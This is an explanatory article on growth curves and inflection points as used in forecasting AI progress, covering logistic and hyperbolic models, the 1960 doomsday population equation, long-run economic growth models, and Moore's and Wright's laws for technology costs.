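# Inflection points and milestones in forecasts of AI progress

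## Exponential, logistic and hyperbolic curves, and which have inflection points

Forecasters of AI progress usually start with something measurable, such as a benchmark score or the length of task that an AI model can finish. They plot its past values against time and fit a smooth curve that extends into the future. Then they choose a milestone, which is a level that would matter if AI reached it (such as being able to do the work of human researchers), and read off the date when the curve gets there. Many of the best-known dates in the public debate about AI came from some version of this method.

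The date forecast for a milestone depends heavily on the choice of curve, because curves that nearly match over past data can diverge widely soon afterwards. The choice also determines whether the forecast has an inflection point. Writers on AI often use this term, which in mathematics means the point where a curve stops bending one way and starts bending the other. Some growth curves have an inflection point, but the exponential curve, the usual starting point for AI forecasts, does not.

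### Four curves and the growth behind them

N is the growing quantity, N′ is its speed of growth (the first derivative), and N″ is the rate at which that speed changes (the second derivative). The curve bends upward where N″ is positive and downward where it is negative. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) defines an inflection point as a point where the second derivative changes sign. In each of the four curves below, the speed of growth depends only on the current size, so the curve bends upward as long as a larger N means faster growth. If growth is fastest at some size, the inflection point is there.

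Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per unit of time, as with money at compound interest or bacteria with plenty of food:

N′ = kN, which gives N(t) = N₀e^(kt)

Differentiating again gives N″ = k²N, which is positive for every positive N, so the curve bends upward everywhere and has no inflection point. It has no "knee" either, because the place where an exponential seems to take off depends on the chart's axes. Its doubling time is constant at ln 2 / k, or about 0.69/k. In the bacterial example in OpenStax's *Exponential Growth and Decay*, a growth constant of 0.02 per minute means the population doubles roughly every 35 minutes, whether it is growing from 100 to 200 bacteria or from 10,000 to 20,000.

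The mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst objected that resources run out. His logistic equation multiplies the exponential rule by a brake, where L is the ceiling:

N′ = kN(1 − N/L), which gives N(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

When N is much smaller than L, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As N approaches L, the bracket shrinks to zero and growth stops. An epidemic that runs short of people to infect roughly follows this pattern, as does a product that runs short of new buyers. The second derivative, N″ = kN′(1 − 2N/L), is positive when N is below L/2 and negative when N is above it. The logistic curve therefore has one inflection point, at half its ceiling, which it reaches at time t₀.

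The Gompertz curve is another S-shape, and an older one. As Tjørve and Tjørve (2017), in *The use of Gompertz models in growth analyses, and new Gompertz-model approach*, recount, Benjamin Gompertz proposed it in 1825 to describe how death rates rise with age, and from the 1920s forecasters applied it to tobacco sales, railway traffic and the demand for cars. Its rule is

N′ = rN ln(L/N), which gives N(t) = L exp(−e^(−r(t − t₀)))

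In a Gompertz curve, the percentage growth rate starts very high and decays from the beginning by a constant percentage per unit of time. The second derivative, N″ = rN′(ln(L/N) − 1), changes sign where L/N equals e, so the inflection point is at L/e, about 37% of the ceiling L.

Whether a curve's inflection point falls at 50% or 37% of its ceiling affects forecasts. Someone who believes that growth has just peaked and fits a logistic curve must accept a ceiling of twice the present level. With a Gompertz curve, the ceiling is 2.7 times the present level. The data may not favour either curve. *Relationship between Modelling Accuracy and Inflection Point Attributes of Several Equations*, a forestry paper on the spread of tree diameters, compares seven such formulas and finds the inflection point of one, the Korf equation, as low as 27% of the ceiling. Another, the Mitscherlich equation, levels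 off without an inflection point because its growth slows from the start.

Hyperbolic growth goes the other way. The percentage growth rate rises in proportion to the quantity, so that a population twice as large grows twice as fast in percentage terms:

N′ = N²/C, which gives N(t) = C / (tₛ − t)

The second derivative, N″ = 2N³/C², is always positive, so the hyperbola has no inflection point either. As t approaches tₛ, the denominator goes to zero and N goes to infinity, so tₛ is called the finite-time singularity. N doubles each time the remaining time halves. With 40 years left, the next doubling takes 20 years, the one after that takes 10, then 5, so infinitely many doublings fit into the 40 years.

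People who fit hyperbolas to population data know that no real population becomes infinite. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette interpret the date when the curve goes to infinity as the sign of an abrupt transition to a new regime, in which the old equation no longer holds.

Hyperbolic growth is one kind of superexponential growth, which is any growth whose doubling time shrinks. *Oscillatory Finite-Time Singularities in Finance, Population and Rupture* shows that a finite-time singularity generically follows when the growth rate rises as a power of the quantity itself. Slower kinds of superexponential growth don't lead to a singularity. The curve e^(t²), for example, doubles faster and faster but is finite at every date.

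### The same curves on a logarithmic axis

Charts of AI progress often have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances represent equal multiplications, so 1 is as far from 10 as 10 is from 100. The height of the curve is then ln N, and its slope is N′/N, the percentage growth rate. The curve bends upward when the percentage growth rate is rising and downward when it is falling, so it can bend differently than it would on a linear axis.

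| Curve | Percentage growth rate | Shape on an ordinary axis | Shape on a logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | k, constant | Bends upward, no inflection point | Straight |
| Logistic | k(1 − N/L), always falling | Inflection point at 50% of the ceiling | Bends downward throughout |
| Gompertz | r ln(L/N), always falling | Inflection point at 37% of the ceiling | Bends downward throughout |
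| Hyperbolic | N/C, always rising | Bends upward, infinite at tₛ | Bends upward throughout |

A logistic curve has an inflection point on an ordinary vertical axis, but the same curve has none on a logarithmic axis. For total cases in an epidemic, the inflection point on the ordinary axis marks the day with the most new cases, which matters to a hospital. On the logarithmic axis, the curve bends downward from the first day, though at first too slightly to see. Whether an inflection point is worth forecasting therefore depends on whether the units on the vertical axis are meaningful. They clearly are for a count of infected people, but this is harder to argue for a score that summarises what an AI model can do.

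A logarithmic axis is good for spotting exponentials, since the eye judges straightness well. There is a matching trick for hyperbolas. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, plots 1/N against time, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line that falls to zero at the singular date. (Physicists do this routinely for phase transitions. Yakovenko knew of no demographer who had done it for population.)

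Whether a curve has an inflection point can also depend on whether it was fitted to the raw data or to their logarithm. Microbiologists often fit the Gompertz formula to the logarithm of a bacterial count, and Tjørve and Tjørve point out that the result is, strictly, no longer a Gompertz model. It has an inflection point on the logarithmic axis, where a true Gompertz curve has none. Anyone who reports an S-curve in AI progress therefore has to say whether it appears on a linear or a logarithmic axis.

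### Why early data cannot show the ceiling

The obvious objection to an exponential forecast, that nothing grows forever and the curve must be the lower part of an S, is surely right for most things. But we can't use it to predict when growth will start to slow, and the algebra of the logistic curve shows why the data are so little help either.

Take a logistic that starts far below its ceiling, and call E the exponential with the same early growth. The two are related exactly:

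N = E / (1 + E/L), and therefore N/E = 1 − N/L

The logistic lies below its matching exponential by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached. It is 5% below at 5% of the ceiling and 50% below at the inflection point. A forecaster would not see the full 5% gap, because an exponential fitted to the same points will have a slightly lower growth rate, which absorbs most of the difference.

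The formula also shows when the inflection point occurs. N reaches L/2 when E equals L, which is when the exponential would have reached the ceiling. A ceiling ten times higher delays the inflection point by log₂10, or about 3.3, doublings, which is about 13 months if the doubling time is four months. The table shows a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every four months, first with no ceiling, then with ceilings of 100 and 1,000.

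| Month | No ceiling | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 8 | 7.4 | 7.9 |
| 24 | 64 | 39 | 60 |
| 36 | 512 | 84 | 339 |
| 48 | 4,096 | 98 | 804 |

After a year of data, the three cases are within 8% of one another, so a measurement error of 10% or 20% would hide the difference. The logistic curve with the lower ceiling has its inflection point at about month 27, and the one with the higher ceiling at about month 40. By month 48, the curve with the lower ceiling is at a fortieth of the plain exponential's value.

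A logistic curve has three free parameters, and *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* notes that three exact values therefore determine it. Small measurement errors make three values insufficient, but enough data points with independent errors would eventually distinguish the logistic from an exponential.

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, argue that the difficulty would remain even without noise, because nobody knows that the true curve is a logistic. They treat any S-curve as a growth term multiplied by a damping term, which generalizes Verhulst's bracket. Early data carry a lot of information about growth but very little about damping. In one example, the curve has no damping until it reaches half its ceiling. Below that point it is a pure exponential, so even infinitely many perfect measurements would not reveal whether the ceiling is 0.5 or 5. They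 also simulate two epidemics, each in a population where 10% of people differ from the other 90% in immunity and incubation time. The case counts match for 18 days and then diverge sharply, so someone forecasting on day 17 should have given the same forecast for both.

Software can fit a logistic curve to data that end before the inflection point, but such fits tend to put that point too early and the ceiling too low. When Sandberg and colleagues repeatedly fitted logistics to a simulated outbreak as it unfolded, the estimated inflection point stayed close to the date of each forecast until the real one arrived. Estimated ceilings tended towards twice the current level. These are the same error, because a logistic curve is at half its ceiling when it reaches its inflection point. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of forecasting methods, also reports that fitted S-curves flatten as early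 and as low as the procedure allows, and that noisier data make this bias worse. It recommends preferring the fit with the highest ceiling.

Early data can give a lower bound on a logistic curve's ceiling. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022) tests this on spheroids, small balls of cells grown in the laboratory. With 22 simulated observations from the first five days, the logistic model gives a lower bound on the final size, which must exceed the sizes already observed, but no upper bound. Sandberg and colleagues generally recommend treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a minimum, except when damping sets in early and fast, in which case the estimate is more likely a maximum.

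Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) argue in *Predictability* that nobody can precisely forecast the turning point of an epidemic while it is still spreading, and that forecasters can defend only probabilities of different outcomes. Ge and colleagues, who favour a plateau in AI progress, concede that data alone cannot rule out either a plateau or continued exponential growth.

So the information about the ceiling has to come from somewhere other than the curve. Knowledge of the process is best: an epidemic cannot infect more people than there are. In a test by Sandberg and colleagues, a fit to five noisy points from a logistic with a true ceiling of 1 gave an average estimate of 0.88, and 1.04 once they supplied the true growth rate. (The test is kinder than real life. They assumed beforehand that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2, a range centred on the right answer.)

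When the process behind a trend is poorly understood, the blogger Scott Alexander uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb whose median estimate is that a trend will last as long again as it already has. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, from May 2026, he accepts that every exponential ends but denies that it tends to end at the moment someone analyses it. Dating the AI trend from 2019, he gets a median of seven more years, with a 22% chance that it ends within two. He admits that the start date is uncertain, but counting from 2017 only lowers the 22% to 18%. Sandberg and colleagues cautiously allow this kind of reasoning for the date of an inflection point when the start of the process is known. They reject it for the height of the ceiling, because an S-curve spends most of its time near the bottom or top and is least likely to be found halfway up.

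### A bend, a level and a change in the process

Outside mathematics, people use "inflection point" more loosely. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in January that the models of November 2025 felt like an inflection point for programming, because their incremental improvement was the kind that "tips across an invisible capability line" and opened up much harder problems. By May, *November Inflection* (2026), an entry on Martin Fowler's software site, used the term as the name of the event.

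But the improvement Willison describes is incremental, so the curve need not bend at all; it only has to cross a threshold. Unlike a bend, a threshold has to be chosen, and someone else could choose a different one. The milestones in AI forecasts are also thresholds. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses one called Superhuman AI Researcher, which *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes as roughly the point where a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than only the best human ones. A smooth exponential will cross that threshold on some date, and changing the definition changes the date. As with ceilings, if a stricter definition requires ten times as much of whatever the chart measures, the crossing comes 3.3 doubling times later.

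A change in the process that drives growth is a different kind of change, because it alters the equation or one of its constants, and the old curve no longer predicts growth. Yakovenko finds such a change in world population around 1700, when the speed of growth roughly quadrupled, and attributes it to the start of the Industrial Revolution and the mass use of fossil fuels. Lifland and colleagues think one is under way in AI. They cite an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the AI company Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI.

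When a tool suddenly becomes useful, its users may find it hard to tell whether a steady trend has crossed a threshold or the trend has sped up. In February 2026, Willison quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who thought that coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically worked afterwards, and insisted that the change was not gradual. Only a series of measurements from before and after the change can distinguish the two explanations. On a logarithmic axis, a lasting rise in the growth rate of an exponential appears as a kink between two straight lines, called a trend break, while a steady exponential that crosses a threshold remains a single straight line.

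A speed-up of this kind is not an inflection point in the mathematical sense. On a linear axis, the exponential bends upward before the kink and bends upward more steeply after it, so the second derivative stays positive. The same is true of the population curve around 1700. A logistic curve does have an inflection point, but it doesn't mark a change in the underlying process, because the same equation with the same constants describes the whole curve.

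## The 1960 doomsday equation and later fits to human history

One of the best-known hyperbolic forecasts was about population rather than AI. In *Doomsday*, a paper in *Science*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated that if the human population kept growing as it had for two thousand years, it would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed. Population stayed close to their curve for about three decades and then fell far below it. Later researchers studied economic output instead, and have disagreed about whether its history is a series of separate growth eras or a single acceleration towards infinity.

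### The equation and the date

Demographers often used the logistic curve, on the grounds that crowding makes survival harder. Von Foerster and colleagues accepted this for creatures that can only compete, such as fruit flies in a milk bottle. But people can communicate and form coalitions, until humanity as a whole is in effect one player in a game against nature. A larger coalition might play better. So where Verhulst had put a brake on exponential growth, they put an accelerator, and let the percentage growth rate rise with population:

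N′/N = a₀N^(1/k), which gives N(t) = K / (t₀ − t)^k

If k is exactly 1, this is the hyperbolic rule N′ = N²/C. They searched the literature for estimates of world population, threw out those that seemed to copy others, and kept 24, from the time of Christ to the 1950s. The best fit had k = 0.990 ± 0.009, which is almost a pure hyperbola:

N(t) = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The typical (root mean square) gap between the estimates and the curve was about 7%.

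This fit could not identify a specific day, because the margin of error on 2026.87 was five and a half years either way, and rounding to two decimals blurs the date by almost four days. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), which *Newsweek* published that day, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains that the date was a joke, chosen because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

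Von Foerster and colleagues also jokingly calculate that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30. In another joke, they run the curve backwards and date the first human to about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. They say they had to extrapolate only 4% beyond their last observation, which is roughly true in calendar years but not in doublings. The population on the curve doubles about five times between the year 0 and 1958, and infinitely many times in the 69 years after that.

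The 1960 doomsday paper had a serious purpose. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, recalls discussing it with von Foerster, who wanted to show that a model with fixed rules was hopeless for human population and that humanity should act on population growth before reaching the planet's limits. The end of the paper supports this account by calling for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold population constant by cutting the birth rate by about half, to just over two children per family. Two weeks after the paper appeared, Science News ran the headline *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960), which stated the outcome unconditionally.

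### How population left the curve

The table compares the equation with actual population. The last column gives the annual growth rate that the equation implies, which is 0.99 divided by the number of years left.

| Year | Equation | Actual population | Implied growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | About 3 billion | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | A little over 6 billion | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 27 billion | A little under 8 billion | 14% |
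| Mid-2026 | 480 billion | About 8.3 billion | Over 250% |

The forecast did well for a long time. Stuart Umpleby's website lists a 1987 article in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms writes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the forecast in 1994, halfway to the doomsday date. The historian Alan MacEachern told *Newsweek* that the equation started to become less accurate at about that point.

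But the growth rate had diverged from the equation earlier. David Roodman (2020), writing for the funder Open Philanthropy, notes that world population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. The equation implies only 1.7% for 1968, so population was then growing faster than predicted. It implies 2.1% by 1980, when actual growth had already slowed, and a higher rate every year after that. The fast growth of the 1960s kept total population above the curve for at least another decade, so anyone who checked only the total in 1987 would have thought the forecast was on track, whereas comparing growth rates would have revealed the problem sooner.

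Population left the equation's curve because fertility fell, not because food or space ran out. The average woman had about 5.3 children in 1963 and has about 2.2 now, according to *In 1963, the average woman on Earth had about 5.3 children* (James, 2026). Demographers call the move from high death and birth rates to low ones the demographic transition. Medicine, sanitation and better food supplies cut death rates first, which produced the surge that von Foerster and colleagues observed, and birth rates fell later. Their equation assumed that a larger population would live better and therefore grow faster. The second half of that assumption failed in the last century or so, as richer people had fewer children.

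Cohen complained in *Newsweek* that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children." That is a fair criticism of the equation but less fair to the paper, which proposed smaller families as the remedy. Von Foerster and colleagues expected reducing family size to be extraordinarily difficult, and the suggestions they listed included legislation and heavy taxes on large families. Yet average fertility is now close to their target.

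The world had about 8.3 billion people when the date passed, according to the United Nations estimate in dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst* (2026). Space Daily's *We often assume humanity will keep multiplying* (2026) reports that the UN expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The peak may come sooner, since an analysis in IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) finds that fertility is probably already too low to replace each generation. UN projections put that point around 2050.

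Unlike a hyperbola, recent population history has an inflection point on a logarithmic axis. It came in 1968, when the percentage growth rate stopped rising and began to fall.

### Hanson's sequence of growth modes

Economic growth did not slow as much as population growth. Economists measure world output as gross world product (GWP), the value of all goods and services produced in a year. Before about 1800, GWP and population grew at nearly the same rate, because most people lived close to subsistence and output rose mainly when population did.

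The economist Robin Hanson thought that a smooth hyperbola was the wrong shape for this history. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which he revised in 2000, uses 54 estimates of GWP going back to two million BC, most of them from the economic historian Brad DeLong. He first fits a sum of four exponentials:

Y(t) = A₁·2^(t/T₁) + A₂·2^(t/T₂) + A₃·2^(t/T₃) + A₄·2^(t/T₄)

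Each term is a mode of growth with its own constant doubling time T. A faster mode starts out too small to matter, grows at its own rate inside the old economy, and eventually outweighs it. The average error is 1.8%, against 10% for the best hyperbola, which goes to infinity in 2004. (The comparison favours the exponentials, which have eight adjustable numbers where a hyperbola has two or three.)

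Hanson prefers a second version with only three modes. It replaces the plus signs with a formula that economists use for combining inputs, called constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

C(x, y) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a = 1, this is an ordinary sum. The switch to whichever mode is larger is abrupt when a is large and very gradual when a is near zero.

| Mode | Doubling time, sum version | Dominant from | Doubling time, CES version | Dominant from |
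|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The best value of a is 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, which makes the switch sharp, and 0.094 for the change to industry, which spreads that transition over centuries. Hanson argues that the two differ because hunting and farming competed for land and labour, while better farming freed workers for industry. Neither transition is an inflection point, because both versions of the formula bend upward everywhere on both linear and logarithmic axes. On a logarithmic axis, a sharp transition looks like a trend break and a gradual one looks like a long upward curve.

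To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumes it will resemble the earlier ones. In the CES version, industry grows about 150 times as fast as farming. A similar speed-up would cut the doubling time from 6.3 years to about two weeks. The start date is much less certain. Hanson gets ten dates between 1963 and 2162, depending on the version and on which past mode he uses as the guide, and three of those dates had passed when he wrote. In one version of the abstract, he says the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century.

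Hanson also tests both versions on data that stop in 1900. The sum of exponentials predicts 35-fold growth in GWP by 2000, and the actual growth was 37-fold. The CES version predicts only 22-fold growth, because it puts the start of industry's dominance around 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of industry's doubling time hardly changes, at 6.4 years instead of 6.3. He concludes that his growth rates are more reliable than his dates.

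Gross world product (GWP) has since grown more slowly than the CES version predicted. At its 2020 midpoint, the formula gives a doubling time of about 12 and a half years. By Roodman's figures, GWP took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019.

### Roodman's single accelerating process

Roodman goes back to a single equation. He states it in a comment on Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), where y is GWP, g is its percentage growth rate, and s and B are constants:

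g = s·y^B

If B is 0, growth is exponential, and if B is 1, the growth rate is proportional to output. Any B above 0 leads to infinity at a finite date. Roodman's estimate, from data since 10,000 BCE, is about 0.55. The resulting curve, with constants that reproduce the values he reports, is roughly

y(t) = $31 quadrillion / (2047 − t)^1.8

in 1990 dollars. It gives about $500 trillion for 2037, ten times the level of 2007.

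The economic argument resembles the 1960 coalition argument, with ideas in place of alliances. Suppose an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it invests enough to double all four. Doubling the first three doubles output, and better technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so each input rises by 4, from 2 to 6, and output rises to 6 × 6 = 36. Growth accelerates because everyone can use the same idea at once. The argument doesn't require people to have more children as they get richer, so the demographic transition alone doesn't refute it.

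History is not this smooth, so Roodman adds a random shock at every moment, which lets a plague or an invention affect all later growth. He then simulates 10,000 histories starting in 10,000 BCE and another 10,000 starting in 2019. In the fitted model, the median date at which GWP becomes infinite is 1527 for the simulations that start in 10,000 BCE. For those that start in 2019, it is 2047, with a 95% range of 2031 to 2063. The chance in the model that GWP never becomes infinite is 1 in 10⁶⁹.

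That last number describes only the equation. Roodman, like Johansen and Sornette, whom he quotes, takes the infinity as a sign that the model fails before that date. In one extension of the model, where growth uses up natural resources, the explosion turns into a collapse.

Roodman also checks whether the shocks are large enough to explain the Industrial Revolution. With the model fitted only to data up to 1700, actual GWP in 1820 is higher than in about 95% of the simulations. The next two data points, 1870 and 1913, are also above the 90th percentile of their own forecasts, and all four since 1990 are low in theirs. If the model were right, the percentiles would be spread evenly. He concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, which supports Hanson's view.

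The two models are less far apart in the long run than they look. If each of Hanson's modes lasts for a similar number of doublings and is 100 times as fast as the one before, it also lasts a hundredth as long. The durations then add up to a finite total, and an endless series of modes would reach infinity at a finite date. Roodman makes a similar point in his comment: the revolution after the next one could come within days. (Hanson thinks it unreasonable to expect an infinite series, and expects physical limits to end it.)

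They differ more in how much warning they would give. On Roodman's curve, growth speeds up every year, so slow growth now counts against it. The curve implies growth of about 6% a year by 2019, but actual growth had averaged under 4% since 2000. In Hanson's model, growth can be steady until just before a transition. In his example, a new growth mode raises the growth rate by less than 0.4% of its previous value in 2040 and by 6% in 2041. By 2047, the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before 2040.

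### The quality of the ancient data

Both models depend on figures for periods when almost nobody was counting. The historian Sean Manning, quoted in *Flipping the Narrative in ‘Slouching Towards Utopia’* (2025), sees little value in estimating world population in 6000 BCE when scholars can't agree within a factor of five on the population of the Americas in 1492. They took decades to agree within a factor of two on the population of the Roman Empire under Augustus. Roodman quotes the compilers of one widely used set of population figures: "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." With uncertainty this large, the 7% fit of 1960 mainly shows that the published estimates were consistent with the curve.

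Using GWP instead of population doesn't solve the problem, because Roodman and DeLong both derived their early GWP figures from population estimates. Roodman's first data point, $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a year.

As far as Garfinkel could tell, the figures for 10,000 to 400 BC in an influential 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer come from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. He found almost no evidence that the faster growth around the Industrial Revolution continued an older hyperbolic trend. When he fitted a rule like Roodman's to population data up to 1700, he got an exponent between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes exponential growth and moderate acceleration but excludes the nearly pure hyperbola of the 1960 equation. He warns that the data are too poor for this result to settle much.

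In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko also starts the hyperbola only at the change around 1700, after exponential growth and then a gradual acceleration. The hyperbola reaches its singularity in 2030.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed with Garfinkel that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, but said that discarding them also removes some of the best evidence against continuous acceleration. He saw clear acceleration in the better data after 1500 and thought three exponentials fit it badly. Garfinkel answered that a transition between two eras could easily take a few centuries and need not look like a sum of exponentials, so the data after 1500 can't show which view is right either.

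Roodman replied that Garfinkel had tested the wrong claim, because rejecting B = 1 leaves open every value between 0 and 1, all of which lead to a singularity. He nevertheless found it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and gave significant weight to the possibility that these episodes are all in the past. Christiano thinks the historical record supports only a "maybe, maybe not" on whether growth will accelerate again. He thinks that is still enough to reject a strong presumption that the future will be like the recent past, and it leads him to look at developments in particular technologies.

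## Solar panels and microchips: how growth curves have forecast other technologies

Records of a single technology are a better test of growth curves than the history of the world economy. Yearly prices and sales figures exist for dozens of technologies, so researchers can fit a curve to the early figures and check it against the later ones. Simple curves are fairly good at forecasting the cost of a technology that is already improving steadily, but worse at forecasting how widely people will use it, because that depends on when growth will slow.

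### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, who later ran the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Forecasters now apply Moore's law to any technology whose cost falls by a constant percentage a year, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil extended it to computing machines from before the microchip. For unit cost y at time t, the law is

y = Be^(−mt)

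In 1936, Theodore Wright proposed a different rule for aircraft, in which cost depends on cumulative production, x:

y = Bx^(−w)

Under Wright's law, each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by the same percentage. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing. An industry that stopped producing would therefore stop improving, whereas under Moore's law costs fall over time regardless of how much anyone spends.

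In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested these laws and four others on 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium and beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They used hindcasting, which means fitting each law only to data up to some past year and comparing its forecast with what happened next. This gave them 37,745 forecast errors to analyse.

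Of the laws Nagy and colleagues compared, Wright's law forecast best, but Moore's law came close. For all of them, the square root of the logarithmic error grew by about 0.025 a year. That works out to a typical error of a factor of 1.5 ten years ahead and nearly 3 twenty years ahead. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws, so the choice of law mattered less than how erratic the technology was. One law, which combined time and production, fitted the past well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison.

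Moore's and Wright's laws performed alike because production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. Devendra Sahal had pointed out decades earlier that if cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g, the two laws are equivalent, with w = m/g.

Wright's law and Moore's law would give different forecasts for solar power if production growth slowed. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) reports that solar energy production grew by 44% a year for 30 years while costs fell by about 10% a year. Under Wright's law, these rates imply that costs fall by about 17% each time production doubles. If production growth slowed to 20% a year, costs would fall by only 5% a year under Wright's law, but still by 10% under Moore's law.

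Anyone who plots AI capability against time implicitly assumes Moore's law. If progress depends on computing power and research effort, it will slow when their growth slows, but past data can't reveal this dependence as long as all three have grown exponentially together.

### How errors grow with the horizon

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) wanted to estimate in advance how wrong a cost forecast was likely to be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, in which cost changes each year by an average amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They estimated each trend from just five annual changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead, which produced 6,391 forecasts.

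Suppose a forecaster has m past changes and looks τ years ahead. In units of the technology's own yearly noise, the average squared error should be

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The first τ comes from future shocks and remains however much past data there is. The τ²/m term comes from misjudging the trend, and it is the larger of the two when the forecast horizon is longer than the past record. For a forecast twenty years ahead, the typical error with 16 past changes is about half the error with five.

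The real errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size because unusually fast and slow years tended to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond adjusted the formula for this, and it then matched the errors well. At horizons beyond 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

They also found that faster-improving technologies are noisier. The noise makes their future cost harder to predict, but it has less effect on the date of a milestone, because a fast trend makes up a given shortfall sooner. For a fast-improving technology with average noise, their figures imply a typical error of four or five years in the date of a milestone ten years away, if the forecast is based on 16 past changes. With only five changes, which is closer to the amount of data available for many AI trends, the error is seven or eight years.

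AI forecasts could easily be worse than that. Farmer and Lafond chose their 53 technologies using the full record, so they knew which ones would improve. They left out nuclear electricity, for example, whose cost had risen. Most of their technologies also had a natural unit, such as a kilowatt-hour, while AI capability has no agreed unit. They warn that the method suffers where the product itself changes, as television sets did.

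### Solar costs and the projections that missed them

A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. By 2013 it cost 82 cents. Anyone who had extended this trend would have forecast solar costs more accurately than the large models that inform climate policy.

Way and colleagues looked at 2,905 projections of solar costs from nine teams that build integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, the energy system and the climate. The average projected fall from 2010 to 2020 was 2.6% a year, and every projection was below 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year. That adds up to about 80% over the decade, compared with 23% in the average projection and less than 46% in the most optimistic one. Past cost projections by the International Energy Agency (IEA) were also too high. A forecast made in 2010 with a simple version of Wright's law was far more accurate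 than any of them.

Many of the models also included Wright's law, but modellers had added limits on how fast solar could spread and "floor costs" below which its price could never fall. Real prices repeatedly fell below these floors, and Way and colleagues know of no empirical evidence that such floors exist.

In the modellers' defence, they present their results as scenarios under stated assumptions, not as predictions, and their projections were more accurate for fossil fuels. Experts also sometimes overestimate progress. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of nuclear power costs in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

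Good statistical forecasts of solar costs had wide ranges. In 2013, Nagy and colleagues used Moore's law to forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030, they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11.

### Adoption curves

Costs can keep falling for decades, but a market has a limited number of buyers, so forecasters usually model adoption with an S-curve. In 1971, John Fisher and Robert Pry described how a new product replaces an old one. If f is the new product's share of the market,

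f/(1 − f) = e^(k(t − t₀))

This is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. The ratio of new to old grows exponentially, so it forms a straight line on a logarithmic axis. The model doesn't require forecasters to estimate the ceiling from early data, because it assumes that the new product will take the whole market. That assumption can fail, and *Technological Parasitism* (2019) objects that technologies interact in many ways besides competing.

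Frank Bass's 1969 model separates people who adopt a product because of outside influences, such as advertising, from those who imitate earlier buyers. *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026) discusses it as a model of home solar adoption. With n buyers so far in a market of M,

n′ = (p + qn/M)(M − n)

Here p measures outside influence and q measures imitation. If p is zero, the curve is logistic. If p is positive but smaller than q, the inflection point comes earlier, when adoption reaches (1 − p/q)/2 of the market, which is 45% if q is ten times p. If p is larger than q, sales decline from the start and there is no inflection point.

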